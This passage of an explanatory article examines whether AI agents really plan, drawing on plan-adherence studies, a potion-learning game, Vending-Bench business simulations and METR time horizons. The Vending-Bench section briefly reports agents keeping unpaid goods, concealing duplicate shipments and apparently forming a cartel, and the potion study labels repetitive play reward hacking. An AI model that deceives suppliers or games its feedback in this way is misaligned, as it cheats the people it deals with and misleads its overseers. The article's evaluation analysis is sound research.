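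- **Predefined:** write the whole plan and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step, look at the result and revise the rest.
- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and delegate them to workers.
- **Search:** write several plans, carry out each one separately and keep the attempt that a judge rates highest.

The model then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context window, but nothing forced the model to follow it. A program matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as preserved only if every step it could check occurred in the declared order. Any number of other actions could come in between.

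Most plans failed this test. On the chores, the software repairs and Mind2Web, the share of preserved plans ranged from 12 per cent for Gemma on the software repairs to 45 per cent for DeepSeek on Mind2Web. The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent, which omits Gemma's software result. WebArena's figures were mostly higher, but the paper's text and table give different numbers for them.

Longer plans failed more often, as they must when one failed step fails the whole plan. On the household chores, DeepSeek preserved 37 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 21 per cent of plans with six or seven. If each step had about an 80 per cent chance of passing, we would expect about 37 and 23 per cent, so DeepSeek may have followed each step just as faithfully in the longer plans. Gemma's share fell from 50 to 5 per cent, far more than a constant chance per step would explain.

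The percentages are also rough because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. Oota and colleagues asked two people to check 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.35, and the program's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34.

An agent may also have a good reason to leave its plan. Suppose it says it will look for an apple in the fridge, then in the cupboard, then on the table. If it finds the apple in the fridge, it should skip the other steps, but the program would count the plan as broken.

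To test whether following the plan helps, Oota and colleagues built a separate harness for each mode to force the agent to use it. The table gives DeepSeek's success rates. The last column shows the best result from using one mode for every task, which they could identify only afterwards.

| Tasks | No declared plan | Plan in the prompt | Declared mode enforced | Best single mode enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
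| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (Search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (Hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (Search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (Search) |

Enforcing the mode the model had declared helped a lot on the chores and a little on software, but not on WebArena. The largest gain, from 48 to 92 per cent, came from using Search for every task. Search makes several complete attempts, and giving the ordinary agent three attempts and the same judge narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The Hierarchical mode also reached 84 per cent on the chores, so the extra attempts don't explain all of the improvement. But a harness that divides up the task and tracks the subgoals does part of the planning itself.

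The models' choice of mode showed little sign of planning. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's declared modes among the tasks and calculated how often it would have succeeded. The real choices did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones, as if each model chose by habit regardless of the task. However, there may have been little to gain from choosing well, since retrying the best single mode did about as well as picking the ideal mode for each task on three of the four sets of tasks.

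### Repeating what works

Unlike the experiments above, which assigned a goal, the game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) lets the player choose one. The player picks one of six potions and tries to brew it by selecting ingredients in the right order. Each potion needs two or four ingredients, and knowing some recipes helps with others. After a short practice, the player has 144 free turns, followed by a surprise test on every potion.

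The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on human psychology experiments. They measured how often players brewed the potion they had chosen, how often they chose the same potion twice in a row, how evenly they spread their choices and how much they remembered in the test.

People explored gradually. They succeeded on 40 per cent of free turns and 64 per cent of test questions, and often cycled through the potions to rehearse the recipes. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people on the free turns, but their scores dropped significantly in the test. Claude and Centaur did poorly even on the free turns. Gemini was the exception, with a nearly perfect test score and about as much repetition as people.

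A player who finds one recipe and brews it for the rest of the game will succeed on nearly every free turn but know only one potion in six when the test comes. The score during the game is therefore weak evidence of whether the player is preparing for anything else. Molinaro and colleagues call this pattern reward hacking, by which they mean exploiting a known solution to get positive feedback.

Repetition alone doesn't show that a model can't plan. People also chose the same potion again on 54 per cent of turns, because learning a recipe takes several attempts. Since nobody mentioned a test, a model that was trying to brew successfully had no reason to learn the other recipes. Three of the models favoured whichever potion came first in the list, which is better evidence of a trained routine because a potion's position had nothing to do with its recipe.

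Experimenters could tell the model in half of the runs that a test on all six potions will follow. A model that plans should then spread its practice across the potions, while one with a habit of repeating successes should practice the same way with or without the notice. Experimenters should also vary how much the model reasons, because GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to reason step by step, its test results improved somewhat, but its choice of potions stayed largely the same.

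### Running a vending machine for a year

In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), agents have to prepare over a much longer period. They run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so Petersson doubted that memory limits caused them.

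The current version adds delayed or failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with 500 dollars and has one simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published by the company that runs the benchmark, gives these average final balances, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

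| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about 63,000 dollars, four times Astra's result, though this is not a score that a person achieved. The averages come from only a few runs each. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Claude Opus 5's average has a margin of about 2,100 dollars either way, so small differences between models mean little.

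The logs are more informative than the balances. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes a case in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the order details, only to find that the supplier had gone out of business. An agent that had considered this possibility could have waited or arranged a second supplier. In the September runs, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. A written policy can mix planning and routine within one run, because an agent may work out a rule once and then apply it for months without reconsidering it.

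Even successful ordering ahead may need no foresight beyond a textbook rule:

> reorder when the remaining stock = daily sales × delivery time in days

If the machine sells 8 cans a day and deliveries take 5 days, an agent that reorders at 40 cans won't run out in an ordinary month. But suppose the agent has 80 cans on day 95 when the supplier announces that it won't deliver from day 101 to day 114. If the agent follows its usual rule, it will order on day 100, the cans will arrive on day 115, and the machine will be empty for ten days. An agent that works this out will order at least 80 cans on day 95, so that they arrive just before the closure.

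### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a time horizon to describe how long a task agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends.

To estimate it, METR times people on each task and runs the model on the same task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. In one form, the curve is

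> P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 88 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 12 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

The estimate is reliable only when there are enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond them and has to be extrapolated from the curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. METR moved to a revised set in January 2026, but it still calls values above 16 hours unreliable.

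That guess can change greatly with a single result. Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of the eight-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 20 sixteen-hour tasks. A curve through those two results gives a horizon of about 52 hours. If the model completes one more of the sixteen-hour tasks, the horizon rises to about 215 hours. METR's fits use many more tasks, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

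Even if an agent reliably completed long tasks, that wouldn't show that it plans for new situations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that notices and fixes its errors can finish a long task by looking only one step ahead. A task that takes a person sixteen hours might consist of 200 familiar edits with a test after each one, while a five-minute task might depend on one irreversible choice, as when copying a record locks the original.

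The tasks in METR's measure come from software and research, where models have had a lot of practice. Researchers could pair tasks that take people equally long but differ in structure. In one, the agent could correct any mistake as it appeared, and in the other, an early choice would determine whether a much later step was possible. If agents did well only on the correctable tasks, their time horizon would reflect their ability to fix mistakes more than their ability to plan ahead.

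### Turning a log into evidence

A long agent log, like an anecdote about a wild animal, describes behaviour without showing how it was learned. Suppose a biologist sees a chimpanzee carry a stone past several trees and use it to crack nuts under another. The behaviour is rich and unprompted, but the biologist doesn't know how often the chimpanzee has done this before, whether it copied its mother or how many stones it has carried for nothing. Outsiders reading an agent's log have the same problem because they can't inspect the training data that forms part of the agent's learning history.

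A useful log would contain everything in the context window at each choice, including the harness's instructions and the agent's own notes. It would also include every precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. If an agent saves a hundred files and needs one of them, a report that mentions only that one makes the agent look much better at predicting its needs than it was. Asking the agent what it expects can help, but the question may lead it to plan when it otherwise wouldn't have, so some runs should leave the question out.

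Researchers can also save the whole simulation just before a choice, change one fact and restart it, which no field biologist can do. The table applies this method to the vending machine on day 95, when the agent has 80 cans. It compares an agent that works out consequences with two that each follow a simpler rule.

| News on day 95 | Works out consequences | Reorders at 40 cans | Orders whenever it reads of a closure |
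|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| The supplier will make no deliveries from day 101 to 114 | Orders now | Waits | Orders now |
| The same, but the building with the machine also closes on those days | Waits | Waits | Orders now |
| A conference will double sales from tomorrow | Orders now | Waits | Waits |

In the third case, the machine will sell nothing during the closure, so the usual order on day 100 will arrive in time. In the fourth, the 80 cans will last only five days, which is how long a delivery takes. Neither simple rule gives the right answer in all four cases.

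The researchers should write down the predicted action for each case before they restart the agent, and run each case many times. If the agent orders on day 95 in 24 of 30 restarts with news of the closure and in 23 of 30 without it, the agent is not responding to the news. The researchers should also remove any instruction in the harness to keep spare stock. They should repeat the test with other products, dates and disruptions, including some that inventory textbooks don't cover.
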